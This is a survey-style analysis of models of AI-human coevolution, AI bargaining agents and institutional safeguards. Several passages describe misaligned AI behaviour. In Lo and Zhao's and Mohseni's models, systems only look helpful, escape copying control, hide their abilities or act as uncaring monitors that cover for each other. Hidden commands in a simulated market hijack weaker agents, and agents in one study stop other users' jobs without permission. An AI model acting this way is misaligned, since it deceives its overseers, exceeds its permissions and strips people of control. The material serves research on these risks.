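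Finally, people contribute by buying, and some of what they buy has to come from other people. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, which people value because human athletes struggle and achieve something. The 0.4-cent limit doesn't apply to an athlete, since no amount of AI time produces a substitute. But the demand for such work comes from people, so it lasts only while they have money to spend.

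Whether an AI-only group would miss people as customers depends on where their money comes from. If a woman earns hers by selling the group something it needs, her spending is just the other half of that trade. Suppose instead the government taxes AI firms $100 and gives it to her, and she spends it on goods that cost them $60 to make. The firms get their $100 back but are $60 worse off. Each firm will still compete for her business, because it owes the tax whether or not she buys from it, but the firms as a group would be better off without both the tax and her purchases.

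## Checking whether helping people keeps paying for AI systems

In 2023, Hendrycks argued that natural selection would favour AI systems that have no use for people. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, published on Marginal Revolution that April, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that it was odd to reach such an extreme conclusion without a model, when biology and economics are full of evolutionary models. He wanted a model to include two simple ideas. The first is that people use and recommend the AI systems that please them, so AI should evolve to please people, at least for a while. The second is that people can pay for results, as they do when they hire each other, and stop investing in systems that shirk.

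Lo and Zhao (2026) model much of this in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They find that AI systems that help people can outgrow those that don't, but only under conditions that the growth of AI tends to remove.

### How helping can spread

The model tracks *lineages*, families of AI systems that share weights, a training recipe or infrastructure and are copied forward together. Each lineage consists of many equal units of computing power, called instances. In each cycle of training and deployment, which might last three months to a year, an instance earns money and attention that are used to create new instances. It can put all its earnings into copying, which Lo and Zhao call "self-directed" behaviour, or use part of them to provide a service to people, such as public health work. They call the second behaviour "aligned", but the model covers only systems' behaviour,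 not their goals, so "helpful" is a fair word for it.

Occasionally a shock, such as a flaw in the shared weights, a power failure or a coordinated shutdown, hits a whole lineage at once. People then restore some of the instances and can favour the ones that helped them.

Suppose that shocks come in 2% of cycles. In a normal cycle, each self-directed instance turns into 1.5 instances, and helping costs 5% of that. After a shock, people restore 90% of the helpful instances and 10% of the self-directed ones, and the lineage brings back another 0.1 per instance by itself. On average, each instance then leaves this many:

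| | After a normal cycle | After a shock |
|---|---|---|
| **Helpful** | 1.425 | 1.0 |
| **Self-directed** | 1.5 | 0.2 |

Averaged over all cycles, self-directed instances leave more successors than helping instances, about 1.47 compared with 1.42. But growth compounds, and a lineage that loses four-fifths of its instances in a shock has to regrow from what is left. Over 100 cycles with two shocks, a lineage in which 15.5% of instances help ends up 22% larger than one in which none do. A lineage in which they all help ends up 84% smaller, because helping protects it in the two shocks but slows its growth in the other 98 cycles.

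Helping people stops being an advantage for AI systems if people restore all of them alike after a shock. Helpful instances might still make people richer and better at repairs, but self-directed lineages would get the better repairs too, without contributing to them. The helpers would do no better after a shock and worse in every other cycle, so they would dwindle. Selection would favour systems that did nothing for people, even if all AI systems depended on people completely.

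### How much helping survives

When people help only after shocks, the lineage that grows fastest is the one whose share of helpful behaviour is

share = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*a*/*h*)/*r*

A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. The symbols mean:

- *p* is the chance of a shock in any cycle.
- *c* is the fraction of its earnings that an instance gives up by helping.
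- *s* is people's accuracy. They restore a helpful instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*.
- *r* is 2*s* − 1, the gap between those two probabilities.
- *a*/*h* is the lineage's own capacity to restore instances, relative to people's.

The term *p*/*c* is the value of the insurance. The next term subtracts the help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake, and the last subtracts what the lineage can do for itself. In the example, *p* = 0.02, *c* = 0.05, *s* = 0.9 and *a*/*h* = 0.1, so *r* = 0.8 and

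share = 0.4 − 0.1225 − 0.1225 = 0.155.

This leaves little room for change. The share drops to zero if the lineage's own capacity rises above about 0.23 of people's, or if people's accuracy falls below about 0.83. Improving one of these can't always make up for the other. Helping disappears once *a*/*h* reaches about 0.41, even if people's accuracy is perfect. It also disappears once accuracy falls to about 0.78, even if the lineage can restore nothing by itself, so people who favour the right systems three times out of four would get no help.

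Making AI more reliable has the same effect. If engineers cut the chance of a shock from 2% to 1%, the insurance would be worth only 0.2, which is less than the two deductions, so helping would again disappear.

### Paying for help in ordinary times

People don't have to wait for a disaster. They can also reward helpful systems in normal cycles with money, data or chips, which is close to Cowen's idea that people spread the AI systems they like. Suppose that they hand out these rewards with the same 90% accuracy. Lo and Zhao's full formula then gives:

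| Reward, as a share of normal earnings | Share of helpful behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| 2% | 34% |
| 4% | 87% |
| 5% | 100% |

A small regular reward therefore encourages helpfulness far more than the promise of rescue does. Selection favours full helpfulness once *r* times the reward is at least *c*, however rare shocks are. Here, that means a reward of at least 6.25%.

This condition closely resembles Hamilton's rule for kin selection, in which relatedness times the benefit must exceed the cost, but with accuracy in place of relatedness. If people are right 75% of the time, *r* is 1/2, the same as the relatedness of two brothers. A person and an AI system are hardly related, so it is encouraging that accurate rewards can substitute for kinship. Unlike relatedness, which is fixed at birth, *r* stays high only while people keep checking whom they reward.

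A system can also please people without helping them. If it earns rewards by flattering its users, it lowers *s*, because people are then rewarding the wrong behaviour.

### When AI systems need less help

Lo and Zhao describe two ways in which a lineage can come to depend less on people. It can pay for its own backups and repairs, or it can gain extra capacity for free. In the example, spending 1% of earnings on helping protects the lineage as much as raising its own capacity by 0.16 of people's. If spending 1% on its own repairs would raise its capacity by more than that, the fastest-growing lineage spends nothing on helping. Helping stops abruptly in this case, whereas it would decline gradually if the extra capacity were free.

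Even without new technology, growth in the AI population can spread people's help too thinly. If people can restore only a fixed amount, the help available to each instance halves whenever the AI population doubles. In the example, helping would end if the AI population grew to about 2.3 times its size. The loss is permanent if AI can keep growing without people. If it can't, shocks keep reducing its numbers, and helping can return.

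Some help doesn't have to be divided in this way. Lo and Zhao note that repairing every copy of a model with a software patch can take no more work than repairing one. Division is a more serious problem for hardware, electricity and people's time.

### Who does the checking

Telling helpful AI systems from self-directed ones takes effort, and people who make no effort still benefit from the helpful ones, so each person is tempted to leave the checking to others. Lo and Zhao model this with two kinds of people, those who check and those who restore systems at random. The kind that has more children gradually takes over. If everyone benefits equally from helpful AI, the checkers die out and helpful behaviour disappears with them.

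Helping can fail even if only a fairly small share of people neglect to check. In the example, if checkers are 90% accurate, nobody helps unless more than about 83% of people check. When checkers keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can spread to everyone, but only if enough people check to begin with.

Having children is an unrealistic way for a habit of checking to spread, because people copy each other's habits within months. One competent agency could also check on everyone's behalf. People would still be tempted to leave the checking to others, but that problem need not take generations to appear or to fix.

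People may also lose the ability to manage without AI, which they need in order to restrict it. In a separate calculation, Lo and Zhao assume that keeping this ability reduces a person's number of offspring in normal times but is essential when AI fails. If AI failed in one human generation out of ten, and keeping the ability reduced a person's offspring by 30%, selection would favour keeping it in about a third of the population. That share would be smaller if failures were rarer. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) warn that relying on AI can also make human culture less varied, especially in creative work, and examine when this might lead to "cultural collapse".

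### Enough help for people to survive

Some helpful behaviour may survive without being enough for people. To work out how much they need, Lo and Zhao use a simple equation for the growth of the human population:

human growth = *g* + *E* × [*f* × *G* − (1 − *f*) × *D*]

Here *g* is how fast the population would grow without AI, and *f* is the share of AI behaviour that is helpful. *G* is the good done by helpful behaviour, and *D* is the damage done by self-directed behaviour. *E* is people's exposure to AI, which rises with the number of AI instances per person.

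If exposure can rise without limit, people survive only if the good AI does outweighs the damage. When *G* and *D* are equal, at least half of AI behaviour has to be helpful. At the 15.5% in the example, helpful behaviour would have to do about 5.5 times as much good as the same amount of self-directed behaviour does damage. If the good doesn't outweigh the damage and AI can outgrow people without their help, the human population shrinks towards zero, even though AI systems still do some helpful work.

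AI that can't restore itself at all is less dangerous in this model. As people decline, they can repair less, so each shock cuts the AI population more deeply. The smaller AI population then does less damage, and people can recover.

If AI can restore itself, luck may decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, in which people could do more repairs as their numbers grew. In 52% of runs, helpful behaviour passed the level people needed within ten human generations. In one of these runs, five shocks hit the AI population during the first human generation, compared with only one in a run where people died out. The five early shocks held AI back until there were enough people to make helping them worthwhile.

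### Control and what follows it

For now, people decide which systems to copy, so they can also penalise self-directed ones directly. In Lo and Zhao's model, a system leaves fewer copies if people judge it to be self-directed. Systems that only look helpful may then spread, and so may systems that copy themselves where people can't stop them.

In their example, helping costs 10%, looking helpful costs 15%, escaping costs 20%, and people misjudge one system in ten:

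| Cut in copies | What grows fastest |
|---|---|
| 10% | Self-directed systems |
| 30% | Helpful systems |
| 90% | Systems that only look helpful |

Helpful systems win only if the penalty is a cut of between about 12% and 56%. A very harsh penalty backfires because it falls on the 10% of helpful systems that people misjudge, while systems that fake helpfulness always pass. Assuming that fakes always pass is pessimistic. If checks sometimes exposed them, harsher penalties would hurt them too. But if fakes take over, the systems will appear mostly helpful until the penalties end.

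Genuine helpfulness can also fade once people give up control. Suppose that helping leaves a lineage 5% smaller after each cycle than it would otherwise be, and that people restore systems at random. Over 50 normal cycles, roughly one human generation, the size of a fully helpful lineage relative to a fully self-directed one falls to about 8% of its starting value.

If few self-directed systems are left when control ends, the fall in the share of helpful systems can take much longer to show. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases in which people first penalised self-directed behaviour and rewarded helpful behaviour, then stopped doing both and only continued to favour helpful systems after shocks. Over the first human generation after control ended, the helpful share still averaged at least 87% in all three cases. In the long run, it would settle at 48%, 38% or 20%. The share typically took 12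 to 45 human generations to come close to those levels, so a check soon after control ended would have greatly overstated how many systems would stay helpful.

### How far to trust these results

Selection in this model can be very slow. In the worked example, a lineage with the best mixture gains only about 0.2% per cycle on a fully self-directed one. If it started at a tenth of the other's size, it would need at least 1,100 cycles on average to catch up, according to Lo and Zhao's formula. Even at three months a cycle, that is more than 280 years. But a developer could change a model's behaviour in a single release, and at present developers act more like breeders than bystanders in an ecosystem. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying the direction of competitive pressure than for predicting how AI systems will behave.

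The insurance also requires instances of a lineage to act independently, so that some help while others don't. If they all do the same thing in each cycle, selection favours either always helping or never helping, and in the worked example it favours never helping. Copies of one model often make the same choice, as they did in Anthropic's swarms, although copies that work for different customers may behave differently.

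Nobody knows the real values for the formula. We have no suitable record of shocks that hit whole lineages, so even *p* is a guess. The limit *p*/*c* also depends on how long a cycle lasts. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they thought illustrative, with no rewards and with AI unable to restore itself. Helpful behaviour reached the level people needed in only 2.4% of them. A reward of 20% raised that to 36.4%. More favourable ranges for shocks, accuracy, cost and the help people need raised it to 99.7%, but only when all four changed together. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and are not the odds of human survival.

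The equation for human growth is the weakest part, because Lo and Zhao assume it rather than derive it from how an economy works. In this equation, all self-directed activity harms people. But a system that puts all its earnings into copying still has to earn them, presumably by doing something that customers value. If the system does people little harm, *D* is small, and people need much less help to survive.

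The equation also models only the number of people, not how they live. A population might grow while having no say in what AI systems do and no share of the gains, or might prosper while shrinking. The results about restoration, rewards and growing autonomy don't rely on this equation, so they deserve more confidence than the predictions of human extinction.

### Other models of people and AI

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) reports more hopeful results. In its model, people's welfare, AI development, governance and conflict affect one another. Of 1,225 starting points, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and the rest to a state with little benefit for anyone. Coexistence scored 0.99 on the paper's index in the normal case, 0.32 without governance and 0.35 with too much governance.

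But the underlying equations move society towards a higher score for safety, mutual benefit and low conflict. They therefore assume much of what Lo and Zhao set out to test, which is whether an AI lineage gains anything by keeping the relationship good. Chakraborty also proves that, under certain conditions, every starting point leads to the same stable coexistence. The simulations end in three different states, so they can't meet those conditions.

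*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. People and AI agents form separate groups of proposers and receivers. AI that enforces fairness works better than AI that is fair unconditionally, which fits Lo and Zhao's result that help has to depend on how the other side behaves.

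Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, gives a similar warning after studying how people and AI would bargain over resources. In the earlier calculations, H, the freight broker, could always go back to making 1 by herself. Mohseni points out that AI could lower what people can make on their own, for instance by outbidding them for land and energy. If H could make only 0.5 alone, she would sensibly accept an offer of 0.8 but still be worse off than before the AI systems arrived.

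In this model, an AI that doesn't care about people gives them resources only to keep itself productive. If it could produce 70% of its output without people, it would give up at most 30% of the resources. Competition between AI systems for human partners can raise people's share only up to that limit.

How much people need depends on what AI does for them. If AI makes the resources people use five times as productive, they can be as well off as before with a fifth of the resources. An AI that doesn't care about people would then have a reason to leave them that fifth only while it could produce less than 80% of its output without them. Even below 80%, an AI with strong bargaining power could push people below their old standard of living.

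People could also protect themselves by being able to make the AI worse off, but the losses they can impose matter less to it as it produces more. Without enough of either kind of leverage, people can stay better off than they were before AI only if the AI cares about them. If it always wants more resources, the care required approaches total devotion as it becomes more capable. If its goals can be satisfied, much less care is enough. Mohseni accepts that an AI might also get all it wants without taking anything from people, who would then keep what they had before AI.

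Caring systems then face competition from uncaring ones that keep everything. Suppose that caring systems leave people 20% of the resources, and monitors catch half of the uncaring ones and take 30% of what those hold. The uncaring systems lose an expected 15%, less than the 20% that caring systems give up, so they spread. If monitors caught 80% and took half, the expected loss would be 40%, and the caring systems would win.

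That safeguard is weaker if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, since uncaring monitors don't report others like themselves. Even with the stronger penalty, caring systems would lose once more than half the population was uncaring. Monitoring can also encourage AI systems to hide their abilities. If people would halt any highly capable AI, and hiding ability were easy, even a well-meaning system that wanted to keep running would have a reason to look less capable.

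Mohseni also considers which people benefit when AI depends on humans, whereas Lo and Zhao mostly treat humans as one population. If AI can buy what it needs from any of several similar groups, it can make them compete, and each gets only what it would have had without a deal. In one of Mohseni's examples, a small elite controls the computing power and its supply chain. The elite stays better off than before until AI hardly needs anyone, even if the AI doesn't care about people at all. Well before that point, everyone else stays better off only if the AI cares about people.

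## Choosing how people take part and which rules bind the agents

People who don't control the computing power can still choose how they deal with AI systems, and they can press for rules while they have some influence. H, the freight broker, can bargain with the ordering and sales systems herself, send her own delegate, or share one agent with other people.

| | In person | Her own delegate | A shared agent |
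|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Slow | Fast, within limits she sets beforehand | Fast, with fewer messages to exchange |
| **Loyalty** | To herself | To her, if it follows instructions | Divided among everyone it serves |
| **Bargaining power** | Her own skill and record | Depends heavily on the model | Strong towards outsiders, weak towards its other users |
| **Who is left out** | People who answer late | People with a poor delegate or none | People it doesn't serve, or ranks last |

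### Answering too late

The main drawback of bargaining in person is that people reply slowly. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents order meals or building work from businesses' agents. The customers' agents chose the first offer they received 60 to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, far more than anything else the researchers measured. If H took an hour to reply and two software brokers replied in seconds, she would almost never get the job, however good her price.

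These were 2025 models, and newer ones may wait longer before accepting an offer. A marketplace could also remove most of the problem by holding all offers until a deadline and passing them on together. H would then need only to meet the deadline, without having to be faster than software.

### What a weak delegate costs

A delegate solves the problem of speed but creates a new inequality, because some delegates bargain better than others. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each got a $100 budget and told an AI interviewer what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then haggled for them without checking back and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

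The company ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time, or the much smaller Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, each roughly an eighth of the average price. A broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

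People with the weaker delegate, Haiku, didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference, so people with a weak delegate couldn't make up for it that way.

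In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested older models in simulated sales of electronics, cars and homes. Buyers with a weak delegate paid 1 to 2% more than buyers with a strong one, while sellers with a weak delegate got 7 to 14% less. H sells a service, so she would be on the side that loses more from a weak delegate. The smallest models also made mistakes that went beyond weak bargaining. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its owner's spending limit in nearly 12% of cases.

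Buyers' agents with larger budgets bargained less, and the average discount differed by almost 9 percentage points between the tightest and most generous budgets. Some agents told the seller how much they could spend. People who use an agent to buy something should therefore give it a spending limit for that purchase rather than access to their bank balance.

Weak delegates are also easier to hijack. In Bansal and colleagues' market, some businesses hid commands in their descriptions, such as a false emergency notice that told agents to avoid every competitor. These commands often diverted all the payments made by several of the weaker models but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

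Even good delegates can waste some of what they bargain over. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), one of the few papers to measure this, studies bargaining in supply chains. Its agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gain, but they took about three rounds where ideal bargainers would need 1.25. Including losses from delay, they lost a third of the gain. This figure assumes each round of delay destroys a substantial part of the value, which is realistic if a round takes a week but not if it takes a few seconds.

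### What people ask their delegates to do

Delegating can also change how people themselves behave. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported, from 1 cent for a one to 6 cents for a six. Nobody else saw the rolls, so anyone could cheat. Some people reported for themselves, and others had a machine report for them:

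| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing the machine a rule for each roll | 75% |
| By choosing example data to train it | 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | 15% |

The less people had to spell out, the more they cheated. Someone can turn a dial to "maximize profit" without having to write "report a six when I roll a two". The results were almost the same in a second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate.

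When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked other people to. About half of the human agents refused to cheat fully, even though they were paid to follow instructions, while the language models overwhelmingly complied. Those models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. A strongly worded ban on cheating in that particular task was the most effective remedy, but it is hard to write such a ban in advance for every task an agent might do.

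Delegation made people more cooperative in an earlier experiment. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) used the game that Huynh and colleagues later gave to language models. Six players pay into a pool, which must reach a target to avert a likely disaster. When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When each person chose a simple program to play for them, 13 of 15 groups reached it, as did 7 of 8 groups in which people set up the program themselves.

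With so few groups, the improvement could be chance, but a plausible reason for it is that a program can't get scared halfway through or take revenge on a player who pays too little. The programs also had to follow explicit rules, as in the version of the die game where delegation harmed honesty least. A marketplace could apply this by requiring owners to state what their agents should do in specific cases, such as when a customer has misread a price, instead of accepting "maximise profit".

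But success came with more unequal payoffs. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests this may be why most participants said afterwards they would rather have played for themselves.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

If everyone sends a delegate, the delegates have to coordinate, and they often do it badly. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a team in which each user had an agent with a single agent that served all the users. They ran 77 scenarios in which the users' requests competed for something scarce but left room for compromise. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, as a percentage of the best possible outcome:

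| Task | One agent for everyone | One agent each, able to send messages | What helped the separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | 64 | 30 | A lead agent told to put the most valuable work first |
| Getting code accepted before a deadline | 92 | 81 | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| Booking urgent patients at a full clinic | 84 | 71 | Firm instructions on when and how to book |

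In a fourth task, a group ordered food or booked a trip together, and one member had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents.

The separate agents failed for different reasons. When they shared a computing budget, many agents in the larger groups did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. In the group orders, the member's request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent paid without having read it. Allowing only one agent to pay didn't help, but blocking payment until the agent had read its messages did. When the researchers reran orders that Opus 5 had got wrong, 73% came out right with the block, compared with 46% without it.

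With fixes like these, separate agents sometimes did better than the single one. At the clinic, Opus 5's teams rose to 95%. So a poor result from separate agents doesn't prove that people should give up their own delegates, though someone needs enough authority over the shared system to install the fix.

Even a modest loss from coordination can exclude the least essential party, in this case H. The ordering and sales systems, A and B, can make 10 together, and 12 with her. Suppose that bringing her delegate into the talks wastes 1.2 of the 12. The three now make 10.8, so the most she could get is 0.8, less than the 1 she can make alone, and A and B will work without her. Any waste above 1, or about 8% of the total, has this effect. In the code task, the loss was larger than that: Opus 5's separate agents did about 12% worse than the single agent.

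A shared agent would avoid much of that waste, but it would also have to decide whose request comes last. Most of the scores above measure the total, not what each user received. In the computing task, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per session, and those sessions usually scored higher than sessions of the same kind without it. An agent that served A, B and H and considered only the total could treat her the same way.

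She might be better off sharing an agent with other brokers. A shared agent would stop A and B from playing similar brokers off against each other, though it still couldn't ask for more than the 2 that a broker adds. But competition law often forbids independent businesses to set their fees together, and customers who paid those fees could reasonably call this collusion.

### People with no delegate

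Some people will have neither a delegate nor a share in one. If sellers make less from customers with AI assistants, they might charge everyone else more. Huang and Xiao simulated this in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (2026), using a car-rental market with 200 renters and six sellers, all played by language models. Sellers added fees that a careful customer could avoid, and half the renters got an assistant that could cancel one of these fees.

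Assistants saved their users $13.70 a day if sellers didn't react. Once sellers raised their basic rates in response, the saving fell to $8.70. Of that, $5 came from lower bills and $3.70 from making sure the renter got a car. Renters who never had an assistant paid about 40 cents more, an amount too small to tell apart from zero. A simpler model had predicted they would pay $3.60 more.

That is mildly reassuring, but the first ten markets alone showed a cost of $1.71 to people without assistants. The cost disappeared only when the researchers added twenty more markets, which the paper elsewhere describes as still running. The outcome also depended on the sellers. In a version without language models, where sellers relied heavily on fees, people without assistants paid $3.60 more. The simulated renters also read the small print on 82.5% of days, whereas at most about 1% of real online shoppers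 do. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) warns that simulated markets of this kind can produce precise prices even when their sellers are unrealistic, so they are a poor basis for policy on their own.

When a seller accepted cancellations only by phone, assistants cancelled in time in at most 13% of cases, compared with 97% under ordinary conditions. This suggests that it would be useful to bar the other party from refusing to deal with a person's assistant, since a right to a good assistant is worth little without that rule.

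### Contracts that name people as parties

Rules can protect people however they take part. In Tewolde and colleagues' tests, contracts and mediators increased cooperation the most. To include H, a contract would have to name her as a party and give her a share she can enforce.

Suppose a contract gives her 1.5 of the 12 in each period. A and B keep 10.5, more than the 10 they could make without her. If they later learn to make 11.5 by themselves, they gain 1 by dropping her. They will still drop her if the contract then makes them pay her 0.75 for each remaining period. They keep 10.75, and she has 1.75, including the 1 she makes alone. All three are better off than if she had stayed. She no longer takes part in the work but gets a share of the gain, so a well-designed exit payment can be better for her than a guaranteed place.

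But A and B have to agree to this at the start. If they expect to stop needing her after the first of two periods, they would gain 0.5 from the contract and then lose 0.75, so they won't sign. The faster AI improves, the harder it is for people to get voluntary agreement to such terms. A law could make exit payments compulsory, though some firms would then avoid hiring brokers.

A mediator could hold offers until the deadline, check that each agent has read the others' messages and apply an agreed rule for dividing the gain. It would need to be independent of A and B and let H appeal. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, point out that a machine's output can gain authority through delegation and an organisation's rules, even if the machine doesn't understand its role as a human would. People may stop challenging a mediator's decisions simply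 because the decisions come from the official system.

### Identity and reputation records

If an agent cheats H, she can't hold it to account unless she knows whose it is. A register could link every agent to a person or company that answers for it, and keep a record of the deals the agent has honoured or broken. This would give agents a reason to treat strangers well and let H show her own record to agents she has never met.

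However, software can change its name. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, an agent that cheats a new partner every round gets 37 each time instead of 30, as long as it can always return under a new name and new partners trust it. If the fee for each new name is more than 7, the agent does better by being honest. A refundable deposit would work as well as a fee and be fairer to honest newcomers, but someone with little money might not be able to afford either.

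The records would also have to include complaints from people, and the agents that receive the records would have to use them more sensibly than the agents in Tewolde and colleagues' reputation games did. Whoever runs a register that tracks every deal would also learn a lot about everyone's business.

### Legal rights for AI systems

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that people would be safer if advanced AI systems could make contracts, own property and go to court. An AI system with goals of its own and no rights has little to lose from a conflict, because people can shut it down or take whatever it has. People know this and have a reason to strike first, which gives the AI a reason to do the same and puts both sides in another prisoner's dilemma.

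Trade could change the payoffs. Suppose each side gets 10 if they leave each other alone and 12 if it strikes first, so peace is fragile. If trade adds 4 to what each side gets from peace, peace brings 14 and neither gains by attacking. But the AI can count on that 4 only if courts will enforce its contracts and protect what it earns.

The argument holds only if AI systems gain enough from trading with people. If the AI's gain from trade falls below 2 in this example, attacking becomes its better option again. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the gain stays that large.

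Property rights for AI systems could even speed this up. People's strongest sources of leverage include owning the computers and deciding which systems to copy, and an AI that could buy its own computers would not need people's permission to run or copy itself. Müller and colleagues want people to have complete control over copying, which is hard to reconcile with letting AI systems own the means of copying themselves. Letting AI systems earn and spend money but not own computers would keep some of the benefit of trade at less risk. It would also give an AI less reason to trust the arrangement, since the owners of the computers could still switch it off.

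Ordinary agents such as A and B act for firms, which already have these rights, so the proposal matters mainly for systems that pursue goals of their own.

### Making one agent responsible

Rules for a marketplace don't apply inside a team of agents that works for one firm. Such a team can harm outsiders even if every agent in it behaves well, because none of them treats preventing the harm as its job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking for a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

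The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

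With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A firm therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of the model alone or from a team's results on another task.

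Most of the obvious remedies were unreliable:

| Remedy | Effect |
|---|---|
| Agents review each other's work, even with a focus on safety | Unreliable |
| Group chat | Partial help for some models in the sepsis task |
| Every programmer is told that safety is its responsibility | Unreliable |
| The manager writes down what the finished program must do to be safe | Some help, uneven |
| One programmer becomes safety lead and may change anyone's work | Often large, uneven |
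| A safety lead and a written standard together | Most reliable |

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency to leave a problem to others when several could deal with it. In their experiments, which used only Anthropic's models, agents in teams less often tested the finished program, noticed harm or tried to fix it. Accounting for those three behaviours removed 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but this is a statistical association, and it was much weaker in the news task.

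Looking after people outside the team is the same kind of job. If no agent in a purchasing group is responsible for checking whether brokers can still make a living, each agent can do its part properly and the group can still push the brokers out. A firm could give one agent that task and the power to stop a deal. The experiments suggest that telling all the agents to be fair would help less. They didn't test a human lead, who would be slower but could answer to people outside the firm. The agents in the OpenAI incident had coordinators and owners for shared resources, so a lead who serves only the group doesn't protect outsiders.

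### Incentives, conscience and coalitions

Hendrycks, who argued that natural selection would favour AI systems over people, also proposed remedies. The first is to reward AI systems for behaviour that helps people. As with the targeted rewards in Lo and Zhao's model, this works only if people can tell real help from flattery.

Another is an artificial conscience, a part of the system trained to steer it away from harmful acts even when they would be profitable. In Köbis and colleagues' experiment, half of the human agents refused to cheat for money, which shows the value of a conscience. It protects strangers who have no contract, record or delegate to protect them. But a firm whose agents refuse harmful but profitable deals can lose business to a firm whose agents accept them, so a conscience needs to be backed by a rule that binds competitors too.

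Hendrycks also suggested that AI systems could form a coalition to restrain any one of them that tried to dominate. Bands of hunter-gatherers have often restrained bullies this way. A coalition may be the only thing strong enough to stop a very capable system, but it could as easily dominate people as protect them. Its members might also cover for each other, like the uncaring monitors in Mohseni's model, so people would need to keep some power over who joins and what the coalition may do.

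A conscience also needs some standard of what counts as harm. *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (Centre for Human Progress, 2026) describes a project on how agents can cooperate without harming others. Its researchers are the psychologist Sydney Levine and Michael Muthukrishna, a co-author of the review of human cooperation discussed earlier. They plan to measure how reliably agents reason about rules and agreements, and to test in lifelike simulations which norms and institutions from human societies help large groups of agents. Unreliable reasoning is a real weakness, since in work the project cites, leading models changed up to 22% of their moral judgments when the same considerations came in a different order.

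The project will also judge the norms that agents settle on against explicit standards of fairness. One candidate is *contractualism*, the view that right and wrong depend on what the people affected could agree to. Under this standard, a deal between A and B in H would have to be one that brokers could accept, even if they had no part in making it. This requires more than that the agents keep their promises to each other, and it would rule out a secret cap on brokers' fees. The project has yet to show that agents can apply such a standard reliably when doing so costs their owners money.

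### Will institutions keep protecting people?

All these rules need courts, regulators or firms to enforce them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that such institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Firms need workers and customers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI can take over these roles, institutions will lose much of their reason to look after people, even if every AI system does exactly what its operator asks.

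The losses could also reinforce each other. Firms that earn most of their money through AI could use that money to influence the law. Governments that tax those firms would depend less on ordinary citizens, and so would have less reason to keep a law that required H's consent.

Countries that depend on oil revenue give some idea of the danger. Governments that can fund themselves without taxing their citizens have often been less accountable to them, although political scientists dispute how strong this effect is. Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, has kept them.

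One reply is that institutions already protect many people whose work isn't needed, such as retired people, who keep their pensions and their votes. But retired people have working relatives, and most workers expect to be old one day, so pensions have support from people whose work is still needed. That support would be weaker if AI replaced nearly everyone's work.

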